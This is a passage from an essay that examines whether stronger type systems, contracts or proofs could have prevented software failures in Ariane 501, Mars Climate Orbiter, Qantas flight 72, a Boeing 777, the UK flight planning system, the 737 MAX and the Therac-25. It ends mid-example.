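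No laboratory bench can accelerate a unit as a rocket does, but engineers could have run such a test by feeding the unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable reproduced the rotation. The Board concluded that the test would have exposed the failure.

Simulations of complete flights gave the project another chance to find the error. In these closed-loop tests, a simulated rocket responded to the main computer's commands, and the computer received the resulting measurements. The project originally planned to include the real inertial units, but in 1992 it replaced them with software models for several reasons. The units were supposed to have passed their own qualification already, the electronics that would generate the test signals were not precise enough, and engineers could simulate equipment failures only with a model. The units also worked in 1-millisecond cycles, while the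 simulator worked in 6-millisecond cycles.

The Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid but still thought the decision wrong, because a system test is meant to check the whole system for its actual use, and some loss of precision would have been acceptable. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the trajectory recorded on Flight 501, and it failed in the same way. It is hard to regard the fault as subtle, because it occurred on a normal flight with no other equipment failing first, and one realistic run would have revealed it.

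### Would a contract have saved the rocket?

Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer drew a different lesson in a magazine column about what they called a "$500 million software error". Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blamed the reuse of a routine without a precise specification. Their remedy, design by contract, attaches conditions to each part of a program. A precondition is what the caller must ensure before using a routine, a postcondition is what the routine guarantees in return, and an invariant is a condition that must remain true throughout. Meyer's company sold tools for Eiffel, a language with built-in support for contracts, so he was not a neutral judge. In Eiffel, the conversion routine would start like this:

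```eiffel
convert (horizontal_bias: DOUBLE): INTEGER is
    require
        horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias
```

Jézéquel and Meyer concluded that an explicit precondition would probably have prevented the crash. The check might have failed during a test. It could also have stayed on in flight, though they doubted that the project would have spared the processor time. They put most weight on review, arguing that any competent test team would systematically check that every call met every precondition and would have seen at once that Ariane 5 violated this one.

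Garlington disputed each of these routes. Garlington's first draft (1997) lists five things that must go right for the review to work. Somebody must write the condition correctly. The reviewers must have the expertise to spot a violation, read the code instead of other documents, pick out this condition from a great many others, and have the information about Ariane 5 that shows the condition to be false.

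He criticized the proposed condition itself because it sets no lower limit, so a large negative number would pass and then overflow. In the version he was reading, the routine also took an integer as its input, so the failed conversion would have happened before the condition applied. The printed column uses `DOUBLE`, a floating-point type, so that objection does not apply to it. Both versions lack the lower limit, even though the example was meant to show how contracts prevent mistakes.

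His point about missing information is a much stronger objection. A reviewer who reads that the bias must not exceed 32,767 still cannot tell whether it will, because that depends on the trajectory, which the partners had left out. The reviewer would have to trace the bias back through every calculation that contributed to it and question an assumption that everyone had accepted. Testing has the same problem, since Ariane 4 flight data would never have violated the condition. If the condition had been checked in flight, violating it would have raised an exception, and the specification required a shutdown after an exception.

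In a later online discussion between Meyer and Gillon (2000), David Gillon objected that Ariane 5 had reused the complete inertial unit as a piece of equipment. The Ariane 5 engineers had no need to call `convert`, and perhaps no reason to read it. A contract could have warned them only if it appeared in the unit's external specification.

The Board had asked for something like that. It observed that the unit's specification did not state the operating limits that resulted from its implementation, and that stating them would have exposed the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. This supports the idea of a contract much better than the Eiffel routine itself.

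Jézéquel partly retreated in his reply to Garlington, which he published with comments from Robert Dewar and others. He wrote that contracts are neither sufficient nor necessary, but that it is necessary to check a component's specification before using it somewhere new. Dewar, a strong advocate of Ada, thought that almost any extra care in this area would have avoided the crash. He saw no reason to credit Eiffel in particular, and thought a language can only make good habits a little easier.

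The "probably" in the original column seems too strong. Garlington shows that several other things would also have had to change for a contract to work, and a project that had changed them could have found the fault by running one test. He did not try to show that a contract would have failed.

### A fault in software or in the system?

Peter Ladkin, who studied computer-related accidents at Bielefeld University, criticised both sides (Ladkin 1998). He pointed out that Jézéquel and Meyer had ruled out errors of design and implementation, which left an error in the requirements, but had then proposed annotating individual routines, which changes the design. He largely agreed with Garlington that this was a requirements error. The programmers had written the code for Ariane 4, and nobody had carried the limit on horizontal bias over into the requirements for Ariane 5.

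Ladkin still held Ada partly responsible. It makes the programmer write the conversion explicitly, which he counted in its favour, but it does not require the programmer to specify what happens if the conversion fails. He wanted a language that requires an explicit "No Handler" wherever a failure is left unhandled, so that safety examiners could search for every one and ask for the justification. He admitted that examiners might skim over it.

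His proposal is modest, and it addresses something that did go wrong, since outside reviewers could not easily find the assumption. It is less clear how much it would have helped. The partners had a justification for leaving the bias unprotected, and it was correct for Ariane 4. An examiner who asked for the justification would have found it sound, unless the examiner also thought to ask which rocket it applied to.

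Le Lann rejected the idea that the failure was a software error. The range of the horizontal bias follows from the rocket's velocity, and programmers cannot be expected to work out that physics. He wrote that if a special-purpose chip had done the conversion, with the same space for the result, the rocket would still have crashed and the inquiry would have blamed a hardware error. He thought the real faults lay in system engineering, the work of turning the needs of a whole rocket into complete specifications for its parts.

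Le Lann later narrowed his explanation of the Ariane 501 loss to a single cause. In *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, he argued that the first mistake was to let the alignment routine run after lift-off. Only an engineer who knew Ariane 5 could have said that the rocket did not need the routine then. The software suited an imaginary launcher halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, which he called Ariane 4.5. Flights 502 and 503 flew with the routine switched off after lift-off.

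The chip argument is persuasive about where the missing knowledge was, but less persuasive that there was a single cause. Switching the routine off would have prevented this overflow. The shutdown rule would have remained, however, and would have turned any other exception common to both units into a total loss. Le Lann's own 1996 analysis lists that weakness among the design faults. Preventing any one of several conditions would have saved the flight, so there is no reason to single out the earliest as the only cause.

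In *Ariane 5* (1997), Bashar Nuseibeh, a software engineering researcher at Imperial College, collected the rival explanations he had heard for the rocket's loss. Programmers blamed the programming, designers the design, and test engineers the testing. He thought they all had a point, but added that leaving the bias unprotected was the right decision when the team made it and became wrong when the rocket changed, because nobody reviewed the risk again. He also passed on a colleague's remark that these explanations came from researchers, and that practitioners were much less eager to blame their own profession.

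### What a range proof would have needed

Unlike a contract checked in flight, a static proof uses no processor time during the flight, so it would have respected the 80 per cent limit. It also covers every possible run. If the conversion had accepted only a refinement type restricted to numbers between −32,768 and 32,767, the checker would have had to establish that the horizontal bias always stays in that range.

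The program contains the formula for the bias. The checker would also need the length of time the routine runs after lift-off and a limit on the rocket's sideways velocity during that time. Someone has to supply that limit because the velocity comes from the sensors.

| Velocity limit supplied | Result of the proof | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | The programmer adds a run-time check and chooses a response |
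| Ariane 4 trajectory | Succeeds | The conversion needs no check, and overflows on Ariane 5 |
| Ariane 5 trajectory | Fails | Engineers learn of the overflow before the flight |

Garlington's Ada example uses values that are only illustrative. It allows a bias from −25 to 25 and scales this range to fill a 16-bit integer. Its Ariane 4 maximum of 20 becomes 26,214, well within the limit. If the bias grew in proportion to horizontal velocity, five times the velocity would produce a bias of 100, which scales to about 131,000, four times the integer's maximum.

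The original team would most likely have supplied the Ariane 4 trajectory, and a valid proof would have confirmed that the bias needed no protection. The later project could have reused the unit and its proof without running the checker again, since it had agreed that the specification did not need the new trajectory.

The proof's one real advantage over the actual decision would have been that the team had to write the velocity limit in a form the checker could read. An engineer preparing Ariane 5 could have found that limit and replaced it with the new one, and the proof would have failed within minutes. This would have achieved what Ladkin wanted from his "No Handler" and what the Board wanted from a declaration of limits, but only if an engineer thought to change the number.

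### Mars Climate Orbiter

The computer on Ariane 501 detected the bad number, but no program detected an error in the figures that misdirected the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite that NASA launched in December 1998.

Mars Climate Orbiter controlled its attitude with spinning wheels, which gradually sped up as sunlight pushed on its single, lopsided solar panel. Small thrusters had to fire occasionally during the nine-month journey so the wheels could slow down, and each firing nudged the spacecraft slightly off course. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes how a ground program called SM_FORCES calculated the effect of each firing and wrote it to a file, which navigators used to work out the trajectory.

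The interface documents required the file to give impulse, which is force multiplied by time, in newton-seconds. But SM_FORCES used thruster data in English units, and the file contained pound-force seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of every firing by that factor.

If a firing had an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, the file would contain the number 10, and the navigation software would treat it as 10 newton-seconds. Dividing by the spacecraft's launch mass of 629 kg, the software would calculate a velocity change of 1.6 centimetres per second instead of the correct 7.1. One such error would hardly matter, but the firings took place 10 to 14 times as often as the navigation team had expected, and the errors built up.

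The last course correction, on 15 September 1999, was meant to bring the orbiter within 226 km of the surface of Mars at its first closest approach. Over the following week the estimated altitude fell to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before the engine burn it was as low as 110 km. The orbiter could survive at 80 km. NASA reports that engineers later repeated the calculation with corrected values and got 57 km.

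NASA does not state what language either program was written in, so the loss cannot be used as evidence against typed languages. It does show why an ordinary type checker would miss this kind of fault. A number such as 10 is a valid decimal in both programs, and the file conflicted only with a document that no compiler checked.

Unit types like those in F# would not have helped the navigation program. It would have had to label the incoming number itself, like the pump with the 154 pounds, and a careful programmer who consulted the interface document would have chosen newton-seconds. On the sending side, the programmer could have declared the output routine like this:

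```fsharp
let saveImpulse (impulse: float<newton second>) = ...
```

The compiler would now reject an impulse in pound-force seconds, provided that whoever entered the thruster data had labelled it correctly.

Even so, the orbiter is a better argument for stronger types than the rocket. Nobody had told the Ariane supplier how fast the new rocket would fly, but the SM_FORCES programmers had a document that stated the correct unit and could have copied it into a one-line declaration. The fault also seems to conflict with Nancy Leveson's claim that she has found no software-related accident in which programmers wrongly implemented correct, complete and safe requirements. The requirement for metric units was correct, and the code did not follow it. She could reply that the requirements as a whole were incomplete, for instance in how the project was to verify its ground software, but they were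 clear about units.

People also had several opportunities to catch the error. Engineers had noticed differences between the expected and measured effects of the firings, but reported them only informally. Navigators calculated the trajectory from three combinations of tracking data, and the solutions based on Doppler measurements alone consistently placed the orbiter closer to Mars than the others did. Nobody resolved the discrepancy. The team could have made a fifth course correction but did not.

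NASA lists eight contributing causes of the Mars Climate Orbiter loss, including inadequate staffing and training of the navigation team and inadequate verification of ground software. Edward Stone, director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, spoke of "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error" in *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*. For the Mars Polar Lander, then weeks from arrival, NASA's investigators recommended auditing all data passed between JPL and the contractor, Lockheed Martin, against the specification.

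### Are such faults typical?

Two famous accidents could easily be exceptions. Ladkin classed Ariane 501 as a requirements error and added that over 90 per cent of failures in safety-critical systems are of that kind. He attributed the figure to an unnamed JPL study that "has become folklore". A published analysis of two other JPL missions provides firmer evidence.

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz counted an error as safety-related if it could have had significant or catastrophic effects. A 2017 blog post of the same title, which summarises the paper, reports 87 such errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. They arose most commonly from requirements that did not match what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with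 the rest of the system. Of the faults in what the software did, 52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo were "behavioural", meaning that the software did not behave as its requirements specified.

Both accidents fit the pattern, since the missing trajectory was a requirements fault and the wrong unit was an interface fault. But the study's figures cover errors that engineers found during integration and system testing, when they put finished parts together and ran them as a whole. By then compilers, reviews and tests of individual parts had presumably removed many of the simpler mistakes, including those a type checker catches. So although the study is good evidence of which dangerous errors remain at that stage, it is a weak basis for estimating what share of all programming errors types could prevent.

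It also does not show how a modern typed language would have changed the mix of errors. Voyager launched in 1977, before Ada existed, and distinct types or units might well have exposed some of its interface errors. The engineers found these errors before launch, so the errors may differ from those that survive testing and cause accidents.

Lutz returned to the subject in a study of later missions, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, in which Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report that engineers on complicated systems such as spacecraft continue to discover requirements after deployment. On Ariane 5, engineers learned only from the loss of the first rocket that the alignment routine should be off after lift-off.

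## Investigations of aircraft and air traffic control failures

Ariane 501 failed on its first flight, and one realistic test would have exposed the fault. The fault that threw passengers against the ceiling of an Airbus A330 in 2008 was much harder to find. Airbus had introduced it in the early 1990s, and the A330 and the closely related A340 flew more than 28 million hours with only one accident of that kind. A Boeing 777 flew for four years with a failed sensor before a software error brought the sensor back into use. The UK's flight planning system processed some 15 million flight plans before one stopped it. Investigators described the faulty logic in the two aircraft and the flight planning system in enough detail to assess what a type checker could have done about it.

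### Qantas flight 72

Qantas flight 72 left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. At 37,000 feet its nose suddenly dropped, and it lost 690 feet. *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary of its findings, reports that almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling and that at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, twelve of them seriously.

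The bureau's full report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (ATSB, 2011), traced the dive to how the flight control computers processed the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The A330's computers prevent this by lowering the nose.

Three sensors measure the angle, and each feeds a separate air data unit, a computer that also supplies speed and altitude. With three readings, engineers usually take the middle one, so that a single faulty sensor has little effect. Airbus did this for most measurements but not for the angle of attack. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. The computers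 therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

1. Every 40 milliseconds, the computers compared each reading with the median of the three.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 was too far from the median, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and ignored the current readings.
3. If any reading stayed too far off for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
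4. After the 1.2 seconds, they took the current average of sensors 1 and 2 once, just as it was. They then returned to normal operation, in which the value could change only gradually.

The last step was the weak point, because the computers neither compared that one sample with the median nor limited how far it could jump. Airbus included the step because its engineers considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring.

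These rules dealt with a single brief spike and with a lasting fault. They failed if a spike of less than a second was followed by another that happened to be present 1.2 seconds after the first began. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with these values:

| Seconds after the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
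| 0 | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.0 | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26.45° |
| 1.6 | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from about 26° |

The average of 50.6 and 2.3 degrees is 26.45 degrees, far above the point at which the computers intervene. One protective function commanded 4 degrees of nose-down movement from the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail), and another commanded 6 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

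A larger error would have done less harm. If the computed angle had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a simpler mode without the first of these functions, leaving only the 6 degrees. That would have required a reading of more than 57.7 degrees from sensor 1.

### Were the spikes really altitudes?

Air data unit 1 began sending false values two minutes before the dive. The units transmit each measurement as a 32-bit word. Eight bits form a label that identifies the quantity, and 19 are available for its value. The rest identify the source, show whether the data is valid and help detect transmission errors.

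The same value bits mean different things under different labels. The bit that stands for 32,768 feet in an altitude stands for 45 degrees in an angle of attack, and each lower bit is worth half the one above it. The aircraft's altitude was 37,000 feet:

```text
37,000 feet = 32,768 +  4,096 + 136
As an angle:     45° + 5.625°       = 50.625°
```

The smallest bit the flight recorder stored for angle of attack would represent 256 feet if read as altitude, so the recording omitted the last 136 feet of the altitude. The recorded spike was exactly 50.625 degrees. Later, at 12,492 feet, the recorder showed a spike of 16.875 degrees, which is the value that altitude would produce if read as an angle of attack.

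The ATSB found that 88 per cent of the spikes in Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) matched the aircraft's altitude at the time, which is strong evidence that they came from altitude data. The angle spikes matched less well. One spike of 50.625 degrees occurred after the aircraft had started to descend, and later spikes of 16.875 degrees did not match the altitude either. The ATSB could not tell whether the unit had stored an old value or picked up bits from some other quantity. It concluded that the unit had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, but altitude is only a possible source of the false angles.

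If that is what happened, it was an abstraction mismatch on the data bus, as when Ariane 501's main computer treated diagnostic data as flight data. The unit's own checks could not catch the error. They tested whether an angle was between −40 and 90 degrees, but they ran before the unit attached the labels, and 50.6 would have passed anyway. After the mix-up, the unit added the parity bit used to detect transmission errors, so the false words appeared intact when they arrived.

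Better types in the unit's software would probably not have helped. Manufacturers had built more than 8,000 of these units, and only two showed the fault, one of them twice. A software bug should have affected many more. The ATSB suspected a marginal weakness in the hardware but never found the exact mechanism. Type soundness guarantees a program's behavior only if the processor executes the program correctly, and the unit's processor may not have done so.

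### The unchecked sample

The fault in the flight control computers was in their design and had little to do with the choice of programming language. Airbus wrote the system's functional requirements in SAO, a graphical specification language with formally defined symbols and strict rules for connecting them. Tools generated much of the code from these specifications. This reduces the risk of mistakes in translating the specification into code, but the unchecked sample was part of the design, so a faithful translation would reproduce it.

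The faulty value was also well typed. A much simplified version of the last safeguard might look like this in Ada:

```ada
if Now - Freeze_Start >= 1.2 then
   AOA := (AOA_1 + AOA_2) / 2.0;
end if;
```

`AOA_1`, `AOA_2` and their average are all angles in degrees. A range type from −40 to 90 would accept 50.6 as well as 26.45.

The flight control functions could have accepted only a `CheckedAngle`, a type like the `ConfirmedWeight` in the pump example, which only the routine that compares the three sensors could create. The line above would then have failed to compile. This would have taken little effort, but it is hard to say what the engineers would have done next. They had chosen to accept a fresh value at that moment, and would have had to decide what to do if it failed the comparison. They might have used sensors 2 and 3, or they might have written a second routine that labelled the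 fresh average as checked, which would have left the fault in place.

Checking the algorithm against a general property would have had a better chance of finding the fault. One such property is that the computed angle stays close to the true one as long as two of the three sensors are right. A tool could try every possible sequence of readings from sensor 1. The sequence that breaks the property is short, because the 1.2 seconds span only 30 cycles of 40 milliseconds each.

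The ATSB thought that systematically examining input values in each mode, especially at the transitions between modes, would probably have revealed the problem. It doubted that the automated safety analysis tools available in 2011 would have done so, because they started from known equipment failures, and neither Airbus nor the manufacturers of the air data units had ever seen a unit produce repeated spikes. This doubt applies less to a tool that makes no assumption about how sensor 1 fails.

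Someone would still have had to write down the property to be checked. The stated requirement covered only a "runaway", a reading that drifts steadily away from the true value. The investigators suspected that a broader requirement to withstand any single-unit failure would not necessarily have led to more testing, because Airbus already believed that the algorithm met it. This is plausible for human reviewers, but a program that searches for counterexamples does so regardless of what the designers believe, which is a good reason to use one.

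The ATSB agreed with Leveson that software-related accidents usually stem from flawed requirements, but it thought this description "may not be particularly useful in this case". Only someone who already knew about the weakness would have written a requirement to withstand several spikes at the interval that triggered it.

Airbus introduced the fault while fixing an earlier problem. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 of an A340 briefly gave wrong readings at the same time, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second hold. In its safety assessment, Airbus found that false data could now cause a dive only if two air data units failed simultaneously, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The older A320 kept an algorithm without the hold and did not have the fault.

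Several other defences had some effect. Each flight control computer has two channels that calculate the elevator position separately. They sampled the sensors at slightly different moments, so their results disagreed during the dive, and computer 1 lost control of the elevators. Computer 2 took over with the same algorithm and, as one would expect from a systematic fault, commanded a second, weaker dive less than three minutes after the first.

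The pilots could have prevented both dives by switching off the air data from unit 1, but they received no message advising them to. Airbus then issued a procedure for doing so. When the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew switched the data off after 28 seconds and the aircraft did not dive. Wearing seat belts would also have prevented many of the injuries on flight 72, where at least 60 passengers were seated without their belts fastened.

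### A failed sensor returns to service

On 1 August 2005, a sensor that had failed four years earlier disrupted the flight of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 (9M-MRG). As the aircraft climbed through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth, its displays showed it close to its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The nose rose, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and the indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, and the crew returned safely to Perth.

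According to *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (ATSB, 2007), the 777 had one main air data unit with spare parts inside it, including six accelerometers, which measure acceleration. The unit was supposed to exclude failed parts and continue working, so that airlines could postpone repairs. The failure developed as follows:

1. In June 2001 accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers give a reading of zero, but this one could still produce high values. The unit excluded it, and the aircraft's maintenance computer recorded the failure.
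2. The unit restarted whenever the aircraft's electrical power went off and on. Its start-up routine did not check the recorded failure, so the software no longer recognised accelerometer 5 as faulty.
3. On the day of the incident accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it correctly, but let accelerometer 5 back into the calculations for flight control.
4. False accelerations reached the autopilot, the flight control computer and other systems.

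The error had been present in every version of the software, but other functions in version 3 happened to suppress it. Version 4, released in December 1998, changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier, which exposed the error again. Within a month of the incident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to install version 3. The manufacturer later removed the error in version 8.

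Claims that the 777's software was written in Ada rest mainly on newsgroup posts, which are too weak to establish what language this unit used, so the case cannot count against Ada. The software still failed because of a clear logical oversight: its developers did not account for a failure followed by a restart and another failure. A reading from a broken accelerometer is an ordinary number, so type checking would not reject it.

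A type could at least keep a failed sensor's readings away from the rest of the program:

```rust
enum Accelerometer {
    Working(Reading),
    Failed,
}
```

A `Failed` accelerometer has no reading, so no code can use one by mistake. But this protection lasts only while the program is running. After a restart, the program has to create six new values, and it compiles perfectly well if the start-up routine marks them all as `Working`. The designer could go further and make the routine require the stored record of faults:

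```rust
fn start_up(record: FaultRecord) -> [Accelerometer; 6]
```

Other code must now supply a record to call the routine. The compiler can't check whether the routine interprets the record correctly, though Rust warns about an input that a routine never uses.

An engineer had good reason to write a type like this in advance. The manufacturer intended the unit to fly for long periods with failed parts, and aircraft routinely lose power, so the unit had to keep its record of failures across restarts. The type would have taken little work to write and might well have helped.

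Later versions of the software deliberately returned parts to service after a temporary fault, so the program needed a legitimate way to change `Failed` back to `Working`. Only someone who knows how sensors fail can decide when that change is justified.

Testing could have found the error, but none of the certification tests combined an accelerometer stuck at a high value, a restart and a second failure. The tests of version 8 did include restarting the unit after several parts had failed.

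The flight control computer compared some values from the main unit with those from a separate backup unit, which had its own accelerometers, and moderated the result. The ATSB credited this function, called mid-value select, and the backup unit with preventing a more severe upset. Boeing had included the function to guard against abnormal outputs, and kept it even after analysis and testing indicated that such outputs could not occur. The Ariane 5 project, by contrast, left the conversion of the horizontal bias value unprotected.

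The airline could also have replaced the unit. A maintenance message had been reporting an internal failure, but Boeing's rules allowed the aircraft to fly with the fault, and airlines decided on economic grounds when to act. The pilots had no checklist for unreliable airspeed because the unit's design was supposed to prevent the problem. Boeing added one in December 2006.

### Two places with one name

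Unlike the 777's software, which kept using bad data, the UK's flight planning system stopped altogether on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, because of one flight plan.

The FPRSA-R program converts flight plans from the format used by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL into one that the UK's older flight data system can read. At 08:32 it received a valid transatlantic flight plan that it could not process, and it shut down. The backup had the same software, so it failed on the same plan and shut down too.

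NATS, the company that controls en-route air traffic over the UK, explained the failure in its final report. A flight plan lists waypoints, named positions along the route. The message from EUROCONTROL included one section that left out some of the waypoints, and FPRSA-R had to work out which part of the route lay in UK airspace. Suppose the flight passes two different places called XYZ, one on each side of the UK:

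```text
Full route:       XYZ   A   ENTRY   EXIT   XYZ   B
Shorter section:  XYZ   A   ENTRY                B
```

The program finds `ENTRY`, where the aircraft enters UK airspace, in the shorter section. `EXIT` is missing, so the program searches for the next waypoint on the full route, `XYZ`. It finds that name in the shorter section, but for a place the aircraft passes before `ENTRY`. The UK part of the route therefore ends at a point earlier in the journey than its start. A later step cannot process this and raises an exception.

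NATS lists six conditions that all had to hold, and the example contains every one:

- The route includes two waypoints with the same name.
- Both are outside UK airspace, on opposite sides of it.
- One of them is near the point where the flight leaves UK airspace.
- The first of the two appears in the shorter section.
- The second does not.
- The exit point does not appear there either.

The engineers had foreseen the problem. NATS had written a guide to translating routes for the supplier, Comsoft, that described logic that would have handled this case. Comsoft used the guide to write detailed requirements but accidentally left that condition out of the code. The tests did not include the combination.

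Like the Mars Climate Orbiter's ground software, the program broke a correct written rule, so this case is also hard to reconcile with Leveson's claim about requirements. She could point out that NATS had not turned every step of its guide into a formal requirement, and that the failure caused no accident.

With the language of FPRSA-R unconfirmed, it is unclear what its compiler could check. The name itself was valid text in any language. The program used it as an identifier, although it did not identify a single place. A better type would include the position:

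```rust
struct Waypoint {
    name: String,
    latitude: f64,
    longitude: f64,
}
```

If the program compares complete `Waypoint` values, two places on opposite sides of the UK are no longer equal. A programmer can still compare only the names, but a reviewer is more likely to spot the mistake.

Creating these values is harder. If a message supplies only the text "XYZ", the program must look it up and choose between the two places. If the lookup routine returns a list instead of a single waypoint, the programmer can see that there is a choice to make and write a rule for it, such as choosing the place nearest to the previous waypoint. The type moves the ambiguity to the point where the text enters the program, where somebody is more likely to notice it, but the rule may still be wrong.

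The program could also have required the exit to come after the entry. This check needs no geographic data, and a refinement type can express it as a condition on two positions in a list. As with the pump's concentration, someone would have had to decide how to handle a plan that failed the check.

That decision was what mattered most. NATS says that the system "acted as it should" when it shut down, since it avoided sending potentially inaccurate information to controllers. But FPRSA-R handles plans one at a time, and it could have set this one aside for a person to enter by hand. In Rust, the natural way to write this is a routine that returns either a route or an error:

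```rust
fn uk_route(plan: &FlightPlan) -> Result<Route, PlanError>
```

The calling code then has to handle the error, for instance by queuing the plan for manual entry and continuing with the next one. If it calls `unwrap` instead, the program panics, much as FPRSA-R did.

Stopping can be reasonable when a program reaches a state its designers thought impossible, because they cannot be sure that only one flight plan is affected. But the backup gave no protection against such a state, and the log did not identify the flight plan responsible, so engineers could not remove it right away. They contacted the supplier, found messages waiting outside the queue they knew about, and isolated the faulty plan at 12:58. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after the failure.

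The UK system stores four hours of flight plans, which ran out before the repair was complete. Staff then entered plans by hand, which was much slower, and NATS restricted traffic to keep the controllers' workload manageable. NATS found no flight safety events resulting from the failure. About a quarter of the planned flights did not operate that day, and the backlog of passengers lasted for the rest of the week. The halt was safe because NATS had manual procedures and could reduce the number of aircraft in the air. Ariane 501's shutdown rule was dangerous because a rocket in flight had no such alternative.

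### Two kinds of 737 MAX fault

A fault in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight management computer, disclosed in September 2026, also involves an unusual order of events. According to AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX*, it affects software versions 14 and 14.1. It can occur when pilots abandon a precision approach, climb away for another attempt and then change the flight plan in the computer. They may temporarily lose the automated vertical guidance that helps them follow the planned climb or descent.

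On 28 September the FAA said it would not certify the largest model, the MAX 10, until Boeing resolved the issue (The Straits Times, *US aviation authority delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software issue*, 2026). Four days later an FAA panel decided that the fault was not a safety concern, reasoning that pilots keep full control of the aircraft and that the cockpit indications are clear (Oboh, *Boeing 737 MAX software bug 'not a safety concern'*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* reported that certification would go ahead despite the fault.

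The panel's reasoning follows the distinction between reliability and safety. The guidance function is unreliable in this situation, but the pilots can see that it has gone and fly without it. The handling of the fault is less reassuring. The Canadian airline WestJet reported it to Boeing after a test flight in November 2024, and The Jerusalem Post writes that Boeing did not inform other customers for nearly two years. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that the fault was one of many bugs that led US airlines to avoid the update. These accounts describe the symptoms but not the code, so they don't show whether a stronger type would have exposed the mistake.

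The 737 MAX's earlier and far more serious problem was MCAS, a flight control function involved in two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing designed it to lower the nose automatically when the angle of attack became too high. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, and it could activate again after the pilots had countered it. In both accidents, a false reading activated it repeatedly, and the crews eventually lost control.

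Airbus intended that no single unit could cause a dive, but a gap in the algorithm allowed this to happen on Qantas 72. Boeing's MCAS, by contrast, behaved as its designers had specified. A type checker would not have rejected the code, and a proof of correctness would have shown only that the dangerous behaviour matched the specification. Boeing therefore had to change the requirements. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

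## Accident reports and recall records for medical devices

The maker of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, left out protective hardware because it trusted the software, whereas Boeing's repair of MCAS limited what the software could do to the aircraft even if it went wrong. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died as a result. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

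The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed many of them. A turntable moved equipment into the beam, either magnets to spread the electrons or the target and filter for X-rays. In a third position, it held a mirror so that staff could line up the patient with ordinary light while the beam was off. If the full X-ray current came on without the target and filter in place, the patient would receive an enormous dose.

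An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that guarded against radiation overdoses. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) did not duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software in assembly language over several years, building on code for an even older machine. The Therac-25 accidents are therefore not evidence against typed languages, but two of the faults are documented well enough to examine what a typed language would have changed.

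### An edit within eight seconds

Two of the overdoses happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. Both times the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, noticed, and corrected it. Leveson and Turner explain the fault from AECL's own description:

1. The operator finished entering the prescription, and the cursor reached the bottom line of the screen. The program took this to mean that data entry was complete.
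2. It set up the beam for X-rays, which included adjusting several magnets. This took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds she moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line.
4. The program looked for edits only while a certain flag was on. A delay routine, which ran once for each magnet, switched the flag off at the end of its first run, so the program missed any later edit.
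5. A separate task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The operator turned on the beam, with the turntable set for one kind of treatment and the beam for the other.

The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area about a centimetre across.

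Rust's compiler would have rejected part of this design. The tasks shared memory with no real synchronization, and safe Rust does not allow one thread to change a value while another uses it without a lock or similar protection. But a programmer could put a lock around every variable and still clear the flag too early, so the program would still miss edits made after the first magnet was set.

Types could have done more if the programmer had treated the prescription as a single value:

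```rust
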